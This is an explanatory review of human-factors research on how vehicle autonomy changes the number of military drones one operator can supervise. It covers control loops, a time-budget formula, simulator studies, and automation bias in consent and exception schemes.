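# How greater vehicle autonomy changes the number of uncrewed vehicles one operator can supervise

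## What the operator does for each vehicle, and why automation has diminishing returns

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot, boat or missile with nobody aboard, directed by people elsewhere. Operator capacity is the largest number of these vehicles one person can supervise while mission performance stays acceptable. It depends largely on autonomy, the share of the work that the vehicle's own software does. Someone who has to steer by hand can manage about one vehicle. When software takes over the steering, and then the choice of route, the same person can supervise several. Further automation brings smaller gains, because even when a drone flies itself perfectly, someone still has to look at the pictures it sends back and decide, for example, whether a truck is a target.

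Large military drones have needed more than one person per aircraft. The Predator and the Shadow, which US forces used heavily in the conflicts of the early 2000s, each took a crew of two, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). The larger Reaper also has a remote crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet. In US civil practice, one person may fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, cites this rule alongside a military baseline of at least one operator per aircraft.

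Armed forces want to reverse this ratio. On 19 November 2026, the US Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The department has not yet published the results of its trials with industry. The number of vehicles one operator can direct under any such program depends on what it leaves for the operator to do.

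### Three loops of control

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide the work of running a drone into three nested control loops. In each loop, a person or software monitors what is happening and corrects it. The innermost loop, motion control, keeps the aircraft stable from second to second. The next loop, navigation, covers routes, arrival times, no-fly zones and areas where an enemy might shoot. The outermost loop is the management of the mission and the payload (the cameras, weapons or cargo on board), where the operator reads the sensors and decides how to respond. Checks on the health of engines and radio links run alongside all three loops, though a busy operator tends to neglect these checks.

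Because the loops are nested, a failure in an inner loop disrupts the ones outside it. A stalled aircraft cannot follow its route, and an aircraft far off its route cannot film the building it was sent to watch. The operator therefore has to attend to the inner loops first. Flying by hand takes so much concentration that little remains for navigation, and even less for the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link many Predator crashes to operators who got these priorities wrong. When one operator supervises several aircraft, trouble with one also draws attention away from the cameras of all the others.

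Motion control and most navigation are handling tasks, which keep a vehicle moving safely where it should go. Judgment tasks, most of which belong to the outermost loop, involve interpreting the situation or committing the mission to a course of action. Examples include identifying a target, approving a strike and working out what to do about something unfamiliar. The two kinds of task can overlap, as when a new threat on the planned route requires the operator to reconsider priorities as well as steer the vehicle, but they respond very differently to automation.

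### From steering to giving orders

Under manual control, the operator works in all three loops. Under waypoint control, an autopilot handles the innermost loop, flying the aircraft between points set on a map. The operator still has to choose those points and move them when the plan changes.

Goal-based control removes most of that chore as well. The operator names a destination, a target or an area, and the vehicle works out its own route. *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop* (2023) describes one such system, in which the operator chooses points of interest and software computes the order in which to visit them, the paths, and how long a vehicle should stay at each. The operator's remaining work is mainly to look at the information that comes back and classify each point as a true or false target.

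Mission-level control extends automation to the outermost loop. The operator gives an order to a group, and software picks the vehicles and divides the work among them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that the effort of commanding robots that work independently rises in proportion to their number, whereas a single command to many robots spreads the operator's time across all of them. For example, ten drones need ten destinations under goal-based control, but under mission-level control they may need only one instruction to search a wood.

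Actual systems mix these modes within a single flight. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group and keeps the drones from colliding. The operator takes manual control of a drone only in the last minutes of the mission. During those minutes, the operator can attend to about one aircraft.

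Systems that automate the same tasks can still differ in whether the operator must approve each action. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), some participants used management by exception. Their simulated drones armed and fired weapons automatically when set conditions were met, and the operator had 30 seconds to stop each action. Because management by exception in principle requires a decision only when something looks wrong, rather than for every action, it could let one operator supervise more vehicles.

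### Three meanings of capacity

A report that one person "controlled eight drones" may mean only that somebody assigned that person eight drones. It may also mean that total performance peaked with eight drones, or that the operator became overloaded at nine. These meanings differ enough to change the estimate of how many drones one person can supervise.

In an experiment reported in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people directed simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Each session lasted eight minutes, and any robot still in the maze at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a video feed. Everyone worked with teams of two, four, six and eight robots. The number of objects collected rose up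 to six robots and then levelled off, but losses jumped between four robots and six. When Crandall and Cummings subtracted a point for each lost robot, the best teams had between four and six. The right team size depends on what a robot is worth compared with an object, so an army with cheap robots would choose six and one with expensive robots would stay nearer four.

Researchers often learn that operators are overloaded by asking them. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues had experienced military operators monitor the health readings of a growing fleet of drones. Although this is light work, the operators reported feeling that they were losing control once the 17th drone joined. In *FleetScape* (2026), expert pilots supervised drones through a three-dimensional mixed-reality map, and their situational awareness suffered beyond about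 ten drones. Performance can also peak well before it breaks down. For a simulated attack on air defences, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put the optimum at two to four aircraft, with serious degradation beyond about five.

A curve can also level off because the task has no use for more robots, which *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) calls task saturation. If one target remains and one robot is already heading for it, a second robot adds nothing, even if the operator has attention to spare. If a study's curve levels off at six vehicles because the search area was small, the result reflects the size of the area, not the number of vehicles the operator could supervise.

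### The arithmetic of the plateau

A simple budget of minutes shows why better autopilots eventually stop helping. Suppose an operator has A usable minutes in an hour. A is less than 60, because people who are busy all the time make mistakes; Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were occupied for more than 70 percent of the time. That would be 42 minutes, and 45 is a convenient round figure. Suppose also that each vehicle needs h minutes of handling per hour and j minutes of judgment. A fleet of N vehicles then needs N × (h + j) minutes, which must fit into A. The largest fleet is

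N = A/(h + j)

With A = 45 and j = 5, the formula gives these results:

| Handling per vehicle (h, minutes per hour) | Judgment per vehicle (j, minutes per hour) | Largest fleet (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 9 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. A result of 1.8 means the operator can supervise one vehicle with time to spare, but doesn't have enough time for two.

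The last row shows the most vehicles one operator can supervise, however good the autopilot is. With h at zero, the vehicles fly flawlessly and never need help with a route, but nine of them still need 45 minutes of judgment, which is all the time the operator has. Leaving out judgment by setting j to zero would give 45 vehicles at h = 1, six times the 7.5 in the table.

A minute of handling saved late in the process adds more capacity than one saved early. The 15 minutes saved between the first two rows add 2.7 vehicles, while the final minute alone adds 1.5. But engineers usually improve a system by proportions, halving the number of times it needs help and then halving it again, so each improvement saves fewer minutes than the last. Going from 5 minutes of handling to 2.5 adds 1.5 vehicles to the fleet, the next halving adds 1.2, and the one after that adds 0.8. Once handling takes less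 time than judgment, each further halving adds less than the one before, and the gain approaches zero. This is the plateau, the range in which more vehicle autonomy adds little or nothing to operator capacity.

The same arithmetic suggests that cutting judgment time helps most once vehicles need little handling. If an operator spends 20 minutes an hour handling each vehicle, cutting judgment time per vehicle from 5 minutes to 2.5 raises capacity only from 1.8 vehicles to 2. If the vehicles need no handling, the same cut doubles capacity from 9 to 18. Automating judgments can reduce this time, but a commander can also divide them among more people or choose missions that seldom require them.

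The formula is closely related to fan-out, an estimate that Olsen and Goodrich introduced in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Fan-out equals one plus the ratio of the time a robot can go without attention to the time each interaction takes. It combines all interaction into a single figure, so it doesn't show the ceiling that appears when handling and judgment are separated.

Olsen and Wood tested what happens when handling falls and the task needs almost no judgment. Participants raced to find ten targets in a simulated maze, with 18 robots available. The interface stayed the same, but the robots had three levels of intelligence. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, a better one bounced off and tried to keep going, and the best planned a path around obstacles within sensor range. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simple robots active, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of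 the planners. Capacity nearly doubled at each step, with no clear flattening. The formula predicts this for tasks that need hardly any judgment, and this was one, since a robot only had to touch a target for it to count. The simulated robots also never crashed, so people trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

### Checking the software and judging the sightings

Automation brings some work of its own. An operator who does not fully trust a vehicle will look in on it, and even a trusted one needs an occasional glance. If this checking takes s minutes per vehicle each hour, the budget becomes

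N = A/(h + j + s)

and capacity can fall as autonomy rises. Take an upgrade that cuts handling from 5 minutes to 1 but leads the operator to spend 5 minutes checking the new software, where the old system needed no checks. The fleet shrinks from 4.5 vehicles to 4.1. The upgrade pays only if checking takes less than the 4 minutes it saves. Olsen and Wood give a small example of how this happens: a user who suspects that a robot measures distance badly will watch it to make sure it does not overshoot. The robot is working by itself, and the user is still not free to do anything else.

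An operator can also reduce s by accepting a machine's recommendations without checking them, which raises capacity on paper. Psychologists call this habit automation bias, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues see it in the US Army's use of the Patriot missile system during the Iraq war. Patriot ran under management by exception and gave its crews about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training, so automation bias was not the only cause. But a veto window too short for a real check saves operator time only by giving up the protection the check was meant to provide.

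The formula also assumes that every extra vehicle adds j minutes of judgment. That is reasonable when each drone guards a different place, but wrong when they all search one valley, because the number of objects to judge then depends on the valley. If 60 objects might be what the searchers want, and each takes a minute and a half to assess, the operator has 90 minutes of judgment to do, whether four drones search or forty. With 45 usable minutes an hour, that takes two hours. Forty drones will find the objects sooner, but the operator can still assess only 30 an hour, and the rest have to wait. The limit is then on how many sightings the operator can assess per hour, and the number of vehicles matters only through any handling and checking they still need. In a system like the one in *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop*, the operator's workload similarly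 depends on how many points are on the list and how often a vehicle returns to each.

This helps explain how one person can supervise a very large fleet. It also means that fleet size alone is a poor measure of the operator's workload.

### Waiting and switching

N is an upper bound because the budget includes only the total minutes of work, not when they fall. Nine vehicles that each need one five-minute decision an hour fit exactly into 45 minutes. But if four of them need a decision at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes before the operator turns to it. That delay may matter little for a loitering camera drone, but it will matter if the drone is approaching a target or running low on fuel.

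Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays in their simulation. A vehicle could wait in a queue behind others, while the operator worked on its problem, or because the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. Unnoticed problems accounted for most of the lost time. When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the fan-out estimate, predicted capacity dropped by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the kind of automation. The smallest drop came under management by exception, where the software did the most. The percentages are rough because the study had only twelve participants, three for each kind of automation. Still, cuts of that size would lower the ceiling of nine vehicles to between three and six.

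Switching between vehicles also takes time. Before giving a useful command, the operator has to review the fleet, pick the vehicle that most needs help and recall what it was doing. Olsen and Wood expected this work to grow with the number of robots, and saw signs of it in their data. Crandall and Cummings found that people became worse at picking the right robot to help as their team grew. So h and j are not really constants, and each vehicle becomes a little harder to supervise as the fleet grows.

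The time an operator takes to make a judgment also varies. The control theory paper *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) draws on earlier work in which a heavily loaded operator completes each task more slowly. Its own model has an operator who becomes more likely to ignore a request as requests accumulate. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) turned fan-out into a model of workload that changes during a mission, which suits the problem better than an hourly average does. One remedy is to schedule rest. In the surveillance system described in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), tasks queue for a single operator. If the operator's share of busy time passes a threshold, the software suggests a pause before the next task, even though the queue grows during the pause.

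## One pilot and two drones: what an autopilot frees and what it leaves

In the early 2000s, the US Army used two operators per drone and wanted one operator to handle two or more drones. It funded simulator experiments at the University of Illinois to study the workload this would create. The experiments are a good test of the budget of operator time because they automate one handling task, steering, and leave the judgment tasks unchanged. In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) tested 18 student pilots with one drone. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) had 36 licensed student pilots fly one drone in some trials and two in others. A journal article followed in 2005.

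### The pilot's three tasks

A mission had ten legs of 10 to 12 kilometres, each lasting five to eight minutes. At the start of each leg, a message gave the pilot map coordinates and a question, such as how many tanks stood at the destination and on which side of a building. The message vanished after 15 seconds, but the pilot could press a key to see it again. On arrival, the pilot put the drone into an automatic circling pattern, zoomed in with the camera and answered aloud. These assigned targets were easy to find, but answering was harder because the pilot had to keep the building in view from a moving aircraft while working out which way was north.

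On the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for a camouflaged bunker. Each leg had one on the straight line to the destination. It was so faint that pilots usually had to look directly at it to see it. A pilot who spotted a bunker circled it, zoomed in and reported which weapons stood around it and where.

The pilot also watched four gauges for system failures. A failure began when a gauge's moving bar entered a red zone, and it cleared after about 30 seconds if the pilot didn't notice it. To report a failure, the pilot pressed a button, identified the gauge and typed in the drone's position.

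In the baseline condition, pilots steered by hand and received all information visually. In the auditory condition they still steered by hand, but a voice read out the instructions and a sound signaled failures. In the autopilot condition they typed in the coordinates and software flew the drone there in a straight line, a simple form of waypoint control. Even flying by hand was easy, because software held speed and altitude, there was no wind, and the pilot only twisted a joystick to change heading. The experiments therefore probably understate how much an autopilot helps someone who flies a real aircraft by hand.

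In the two-drone study, each drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. Twelve pilots worked in each condition, and every pilot flew one mission with a single drone and one with two.

### The cost of a second drone

The table gives the average results. In each cell, the first number is for one drone and the second is for two.

| Measure | Hand flying | Hand flying with audio | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
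| Deviation from the route (metres) | 2,785 → 2,796 | 2,775 → 2,766 | 0 → 0 |
| Bunkers found (%) | 57 → 40 | 45 → 28 | 92 → 79 |
| System failures noticed (%) | 85 → 73 | 92 → 98 | 93 → 83 |
| Time to notice a failure (seconds) | 7.2 → 10.9 | 3.6 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 11.2 |
| Time to report on an assigned target (seconds) | 28.8 → 29.1 | 21.9 → 26.9 | 21.2 → 25.6 |
| Requests to repeat instructions (per leg) | 2.9 → 4.2 | 1.8 → 3.1 | 1.5 → 1.9 |

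The two-drone figures in the last row are the published figures divided by ten. Wickens and colleagues list 41.63, 31.25 and 18.88 per leg, but their graph of the same data stops at six, so the listed figures are almost certainly totals for ten legs.

Pilots steered no worse with two drones than with one, and the speed and accuracy of their reports on assigned targets did not change reliably. Wickens and colleagues infer that pilots put these main mission tasks first and let the others suffer. The steering task may also have been too easy to reveal a loss, since a drone left alone held its heading. In the one-drone study, however, Wickens and Dixon found that steering error in the baseline condition grew by 61 percent from the first half of a mission to the second. They could not tell whether the cause was fatigue, a loss of concentration or a shift of attention from steering to monitoring.

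Adding a second drone hurt the search for bunkers most. The share found fell by 17 percentage points under hand flying, with or without audio, and by 13 under the autopilot. Part of the autopilot's advantage came from keeping the drones on the straight line where the bunkers lay. Hand-flown drones strayed so far from it that about three in ten bunkers never appeared on camera. Among the bunkers that did appear, hand-flying pilots in the baseline condition found 76 percent with one drone and 52 percent with two, a drop of 24 points. Pilots with the autopilot found 92 and 79 percent, a drop of 13 points, so automating the steering removed nearly half of the loss.

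The autopilot also removed most of the extra requests for instructions. Once pilots had typed in the coordinates, they had to remember only the question.

The autopilot helped much less with monitoring the gauges. With two drones, pilots took about 11 seconds to notice a failure whether or not they had an autopilot. The share of failures the autopilot group noticed was 10 percentage points lower with two drones than with one. The audio alerts removed this loss, and pilots who had them noticed failures in under four seconds with either one drone or two. Each aid helped most with the display it freed pilots from having to keep checking, which was the map for the autopilot and the gauges for the alerts. Pilots still had to search both camera pictures.

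A pilot finds more bunkers with two drones than with one, despite a lower detection rate, because two drones pass over twice as many. Over ten legs, a hand-flying pilot in the baseline condition would find 5.7 bunkers with one drone and 8 with two. With the autopilot, the totals would be 9.2 and 15.8. A pilot with one hand-flown drone would therefore find more bunkers by adding an autopilot than by adding a second hand-flown drone, though the straight flight path accounts for some of that. Two pilots with one automated drone each would find 18.4, which is 2.6 more than one pilot with two automated drones. An army short of pilots might accept that difference when surveying a wide area, but not when each missed bunker could fire on its troops.

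### When the pilot has to examine an image

The one-drone study shows most clearly that an autopilot cannot free the attention a pilot needs to examine bunkers and targets. Wickens and Dixon timed the system failures for particular moments in the flight. In the baseline condition, pilots noticed 85 percent of failures during ordinary flight but only 72 percent while examining a bunker. Across all conditions, they also responded about 7 seconds later when examining a bunker and 10 seconds later when examining an assigned target.

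During ordinary flight, both the autopilot and the audio alerts raised the share of failures that pilots noticed. During image inspection, neither made a reliable difference. The autopilot could not have helped there, because the drone circled its target automatically in every condition and steering already took none of the pilot's time. The pilot was still fully occupied with aiming the camera, counting the vehicles and working out the compass directions.

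More surprisingly, the alerts did not help, even though a pilot can hear a sound while looking elsewhere. Wickens and Dixon suggest that pilots either failed to register the sound or chose to ignore it. They call this cognitive tunneling, a fixation on one task that leaves others unattended for too long. Failures also interfered with the search for bunkers. When a failure occurred just before a bunker came into view, pilots in the baseline condition found 17 percent of the bunkers, compared with about 50 percent otherwise.

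In the two-drone study, Wickens and colleagues offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the best two pilots in each group of six. This time the alerts also worked during image inspection, and pilots who had them noticed nearly every failure. The researchers concluded that tunneling is more a strategy than a fixed limit, and that pilots can overcome it if they try harder. That is plausible, but the second study also used different pilots and tested each in only one condition, and no group flew without prizes for comparison. There were also too few failures of each type to test the types separately.

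### One channel or several resources

Wickens and colleagues used the experiment to compare three accounts of why tasks interfere with each other. According to strict single-channel theory, a person can process only one task at a time, so doing two tasks together takes as long as doing one after the other. According to single-resource theory, attention is one limited supply that a person can share between tasks, so easy tasks can overlap but hard ones interfere with each other. According to multiple-resource theory, attention consists of partly separate supplies, such as one for seeing and another for hearing. Listening should then interfere less with a visual task than a second visual task would.

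The formula N = A/(h + j + s) adds up minutes as if the operator could attend to only one thing at a time. If a pilot can listen for one drone's alarm while studying another drone's picture, some of those minutes overlap and the formula underestimates how many drones the pilot can supervise. It overestimates the number if switching between the two tasks takes extra time.

When events on the two drones coincided, pilots flying by hand in the baseline condition took longer to deal with both than the sum of the times for each alone. They seemed to move back and forth between the monitors, losing time at each switch. The extra time was much smaller with the autopilot or audio alerts. When a failure on one drone coincided with a target on the other, pilots with audio alerts finished both in less than the sum of the separate times, which strict single-channel theory rules out. However, there were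 too few of these cases for a statistical test.

Strict single-channel theory also predicts that a second task has to wait until the first is finished, so the sooner it arrives, the longer it should wait. The gap between the two tasks' arrivals should therefore have a strong negative correlation with response time, but Wickens and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13. Pilots evidently turned to the new task before they had finished the old one. They may still have done one thing at a time and switched quickly, as a looser version of the theory holds.

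The researchers also found that pilots finished the first task faster when the second arrived soon after it, and took this as a sign of extra effort. The inference is weak because they analysed only tasks that overlapped. A second task that arrives late can overlap only with a first task that is already running long, so shorter gaps would go with shorter first tasks even if nobody tried harder.

To test single-resource theory, Wickens and colleagues rated the demands of every task from 0 to 2 and added up the ratings for tasks that ran together. They compared these sums with performance in the six combinations of condition and number of drones. The correlation was 0.93 for bunkers found and 0.96 for repeated instructions, but only 0.49 for the share of failures noticed and 0.18 for the time to notice them. The theory does not distinguish between signals that are seen and signals that are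 heard, and this difference mattered a lot for failures. With only six data points, even the high correlations are only suggestive.

Wickens and colleagues concluded that a useful model needs elements of all three theories. For the time budget, this means that the time a pilot spends on separate visual tasks mostly adds up, with some more lost to switching between them, while time spent listening can partly overlap with time spent looking.

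### Alerts that are sometimes wrong

The autopilot and alerts in these studies never failed. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested what happens when alerts fail. Thirty-nine student pilots, split into four groups, each flew one drone with no alerts, perfect alerts, or one of two sets of alerts that were 60 percent reliable. Over the ten system failures in a session, one unreliable set gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

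| Alerts | Failures noticed during image inspection (%) | Time to respond during inspection (seconds) | Bunkers found in quiet flight (%) | Looking time spent on the gauges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 11.5 | 89 | 13.0 |
| Perfect | 100 | 4.8 | 82 | 5.7 |
| Mostly false alarms | 42 | 23.3 | 75 | 11.3 |
| Mostly misses | 58 | 14.8 | 61 | 18.6 |

In quiet flight, every group noticed every failure, but pilots with even unreliable alerts responded in a little over 3 seconds, compared with about 7 for pilots without alerts. When pilots were inspecting images and most needed help, unreliable alerts were worse than no alerts.

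Eye tracking shows how the two types of error affected the pilots. Those who had heard false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after the next alert, compared with 4.5 for pilots with perfect alerts, and then spent roughly 7 seconds more checking that the failure was real. Pilots whose alerts missed failures looked promptly when one sounded, but they did not trust the lack of an alert to mean that nothing had failed, so they spent more time watching the gauges than pilots with no alerts at all. This is the checking time, s, in the budget, and here it was greater than the time the alerts saved. It left these pilots less time for the camera picture, which they watched for 45.5 percent of their looking time, compared with 58.7 percent for pilots with perfect alerts. They also found the fewest bunkers, though with about ten pilots per group that difference could be due to chance.

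False alarms may also impair performance between alerts. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. The experiment did not simulate drones, but it had far more alert errors, 32 in 80 trials, which made their effects easier to measure. Students with false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students whose alerts missed failures. They also tracked the target much less accurately than students with perfect alerts, even when no alert was sounding, which suggests that they were less willing to treat silence as a sign that all was well and kept checking the gauge themselves. Designers usually set alerts to produce false alarms rather than misses. That makes sense if a missed failure could destroy the aircraft, but the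 extra alarms take the operator's attention from other work.

Wickens and colleagues estimate that automated alerts stop being useful below about 70 percent reliability. That figure does not show how reliable an autopilot has to be, and an autopilot's mistake could send the drone off course as well as distract the pilot.

### Beyond two drones

The 2003 report gives "only a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one person can control two drones. Pilots flying two drones completed the basic mission, but even with help they found a smaller share of the bunkers. The automation never failed in the experiment, and Wickens and colleagues expected substantial problems with two drones if it were imperfect. They did not test three or more drones, so all of the experiment's evidence concerns the step from one drone to two, although a later comparison of studies uses the experiment as three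 data points.

The eye-tracking figures suggest why further steps would be harder. In quiet flight with one drone and perfect alerts, pilots spent 59 percent of their time looking at the camera picture. A pilot who looked at nothing else and split the time equally could give each of two pictures 50 percent, or each of three 33 percent. Pilots with only one drone may look at its picture more than they need to, so these smaller shares do not translate directly into missed targets. A better autopilot cannot raise these limits, so to search more pictures equally well, the pilot would need software that finds possible targets or another person to share the looking.

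## Four drones and an automated planner: when more automation did not help

In the Illinois experiments, an autopilot took over the steering, but pilots still had to search the pictures and assess what they found. Other researchers began with drones that flew themselves and varied how many decisions the software made, such as which target to attack and when to fire. In several of these experiments, more automation didn't let one person supervise more drones, because operators spent the time they saved checking the software's proposals or rearranging its schedules.

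### Approving actions or vetoing them

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had operators find targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They compared manual control with management by consent, where the software waits for approval, and management by exception, where it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. They also varied the accuracy of the software's advice. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, summarise the results. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose. Management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), but it did not always reduce the workload that operators reported.

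Consent beat manual control because the software prepared each action and the operator only had to approve it. Its advantage over exception is more surprising, because exception demands even less of the operator, but the findings on trust suggest a reason. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that when the software in Ruff's study was less reliable, operators trusted it less as the number of drones grew, but trusted it more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. An operator who has to approve every action looks at each one at least briefly, and so learns what the drones are doing and how often the software is wrong. Under exception, an operator can let proposals pass unread, and then has little time to catch a mistake by a drone he or she has not been following.

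In a follow-up by Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2004), consent lost its advantage, and neither performance nor workload differed significantly between consent and exception with two or four drones. Participants had a higher workload and performed worse with four drones than with two. According to Mitchell and colleagues, when the software announced an action under exception, participants carried it out themselves instead of waiting for the software to do it, as the designers had intended, so in practice they were working under something close to consent.

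A second experiment in the follow-up kept the number of drones at four and varied the time allowed for a veto. Consent and exception again produced equal results, but shorter limits raised workload and lowered performance. Operators insisted on acting before the software did, so a shorter limit hurried them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the operators either did not evaluate the recommendations properly or did not trust the software. These would be opposite problems, since a person may press the button at once because checking seems unnecessary or because leaving the action to the computer seems unsafe. The experiment could not show which reason applied.

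*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a later Air Force experiment in which people supervised one or three vehicles and planned routes with different amounts of automated help. They took longer when automation was high, because they spent time verifying the advice of an imperfect route planner. This checking time, s in the budget of operator time, was larger than the time the automation saved.

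Ruff and Calhoun also tested two tasks done in sequence. When new places to photograph came up, the operator assigned them to drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. People finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. In a busier follow-up, operators with mixed levels made more mistakes about what the software was set to do. Automating only one of two closely linked tasks can therefore slow down both. High automation did seem to leave people more time for analysing images, which is a reason not to keep both tasks manual.

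### Scheduling help for four attack drones

Cummings and Mitchell (2007), in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested management by exception in a much more hurried mission, using the same simulation with which they estimated how waiting reduces operator capacity. The twelve participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, and each supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets in 30 minutes. At each target, the operator had 10 seconds to begin arming the weapon and another 20 to fire it.

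Unexpected events, such as a new target or a fault that forced a drone to return to base, disrupted the plan. Each participant completed a quiet session with seven such events and a busy one with 13, where two or three could occur within a minute. Three participants used each of the four kinds of software help.

| Kind of help | What the software did | What the operator still had to do |
|---|---|---|
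| Text table | Listed deadlines, arrival times and the next expected action | Change plans, arm and fire |
| Timeline | Showed the schedule as colored bars | Change plans, arm and fire |
| Recommendations | Added warnings of busy periods to the timeline and suggested moving particular attacks | Judge the suggestions, change plans, arm and fire |
| Exception | Added automatic arming and firing to the timeline | Change plans and veto wrong attacks within 30 seconds |

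Participants earned up to 1,000 points for destroying the right targets and assessing the damage afterwards, and lost points for errors such as flying into enemy fire. In the quiet session, the kind of help made no reliable difference. In the busy session, exception had the best average score and recommendations the worst. The text table and the timeline fell between them, and neither was reliably worse than exception. With three people in each group, the experiment could detect only a very large difference, so it cannot establish that automatic firing was no better than the text table.

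### Recommendations that created work

The recommendation software should have helped operators spread their work out. It identified upcoming moments when several drones would need attention at the same time, highlighted them on the timeline and suggested moving one of the attacks, which required the operator to ask headquarters for a delay. Headquarters almost always agreed to a request made 15 minutes or more ahead, but never to one made just before the deadline.

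People with recommendations made an average of 27 such requests in the busy session, compared with five for people with the text table. The highlighted warnings led them to try to fix the whole schedule, and each change could disrupt the timing of later attacks. The software suggested how to resolve one conflict without checking whether the change would cause another. Its predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead, but Cummings and Mitchell found that busy operators treated them all as equally likely.

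Mitchell and colleagues saw that people with the timeline or the recommendations concentrated on the schedule and neglected the map. Some sent drones through areas where the enemy could shoot at them. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed an attack was due, but the drone was circling the wrong target. People with the text table could not easily see conflicts far ahead, so they dealt with immediate problems and kept switching between the schedule and the map. They felt busy even in the quiet session, but they still did reasonably well.

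Further experiments in Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee (2007), *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, support this explanation. Operators did better when a scheduling aid's recommendations were more local than when they were more global. Even a correct forecast of the whole mission may be a poor aid if it gives a busy operator more problems to work on.

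### What automatic firing freed

Operators in the exception group no longer had to remember to arm and fire, and the drones spent less time waiting for them. But this does not show that they could have supervised a fifth drone. The researchers measured spare attention by how quickly participants answered questions in a chat window, and the exception group was not reliably faster than the group with the text table. Mitchell and colleagues think people had to work harder to keep track of actions they were not performing themselves.

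The exception group also received the highest ratings for awareness of the current situation, though this may be partly because of how the researchers calculated the ratings. They counted how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them, and automatic firing shortens that wait whether or not the operator is paying attention. The exception group was rated no better at anticipating future events.

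Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of all waiting in the quiet session and 72 percent in the busy one, and participants with more of this waiting scored lower (a correlation of –0.89). Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to stay aware of events limits how many vehicles a person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. The correlation somewhat exaggerates the effect of this waiting, since a missed target both added waiting time and lowered the score. Still, software that shortens each task will probably do little for a drone whose problem the operator hasn't noticed.

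Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target during the mission, and an operator who overlooked the message could destroy the target by mistake. This happened once in the quiet sessions and seven times in the busy ones. Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias, or unchecked trust in the software, because the exception group made more of these errors than the groups with the timeline or the recommendations. However, the group with the text table, who fired every weapon themselves, made the most. With only eight errors, the differences between groups were far from significant. The evidence supports the pressure of the busy sessions as a cause more than it supports automatic firing.

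The way the exception group cancelled attacks is also evidence against simple complacency. Its members correctly stopped arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto button in only five of these cases. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps and suggests that they understood why the attack had to stop.

Some operators had too much to do even with four drones. Cummings and Mitchell compare two of them. One spent much of the time actively supervising only two drones at once and missed three targets. The other tried to keep all four going, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets.

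### Why exception did better in one study and consent in another

Cummings and Mitchell compare their recommendations with Ruff's management by consent, which makes the two studies look more contradictory than they are. On a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, the recommendations are at level 4, where the computer suggests an action. Management by consent is at level 5, where the computer also carries out the action once the operator approves. Operators in Ruff's study could finish a task by approving it, but those in the scheduling study who liked a suggestion still had to request the delay, wait for an answer and deal with its effects on later targets. The poor results are therefore weak evidence of how consent would have performed if the software had prepared each attack and waited for one click.

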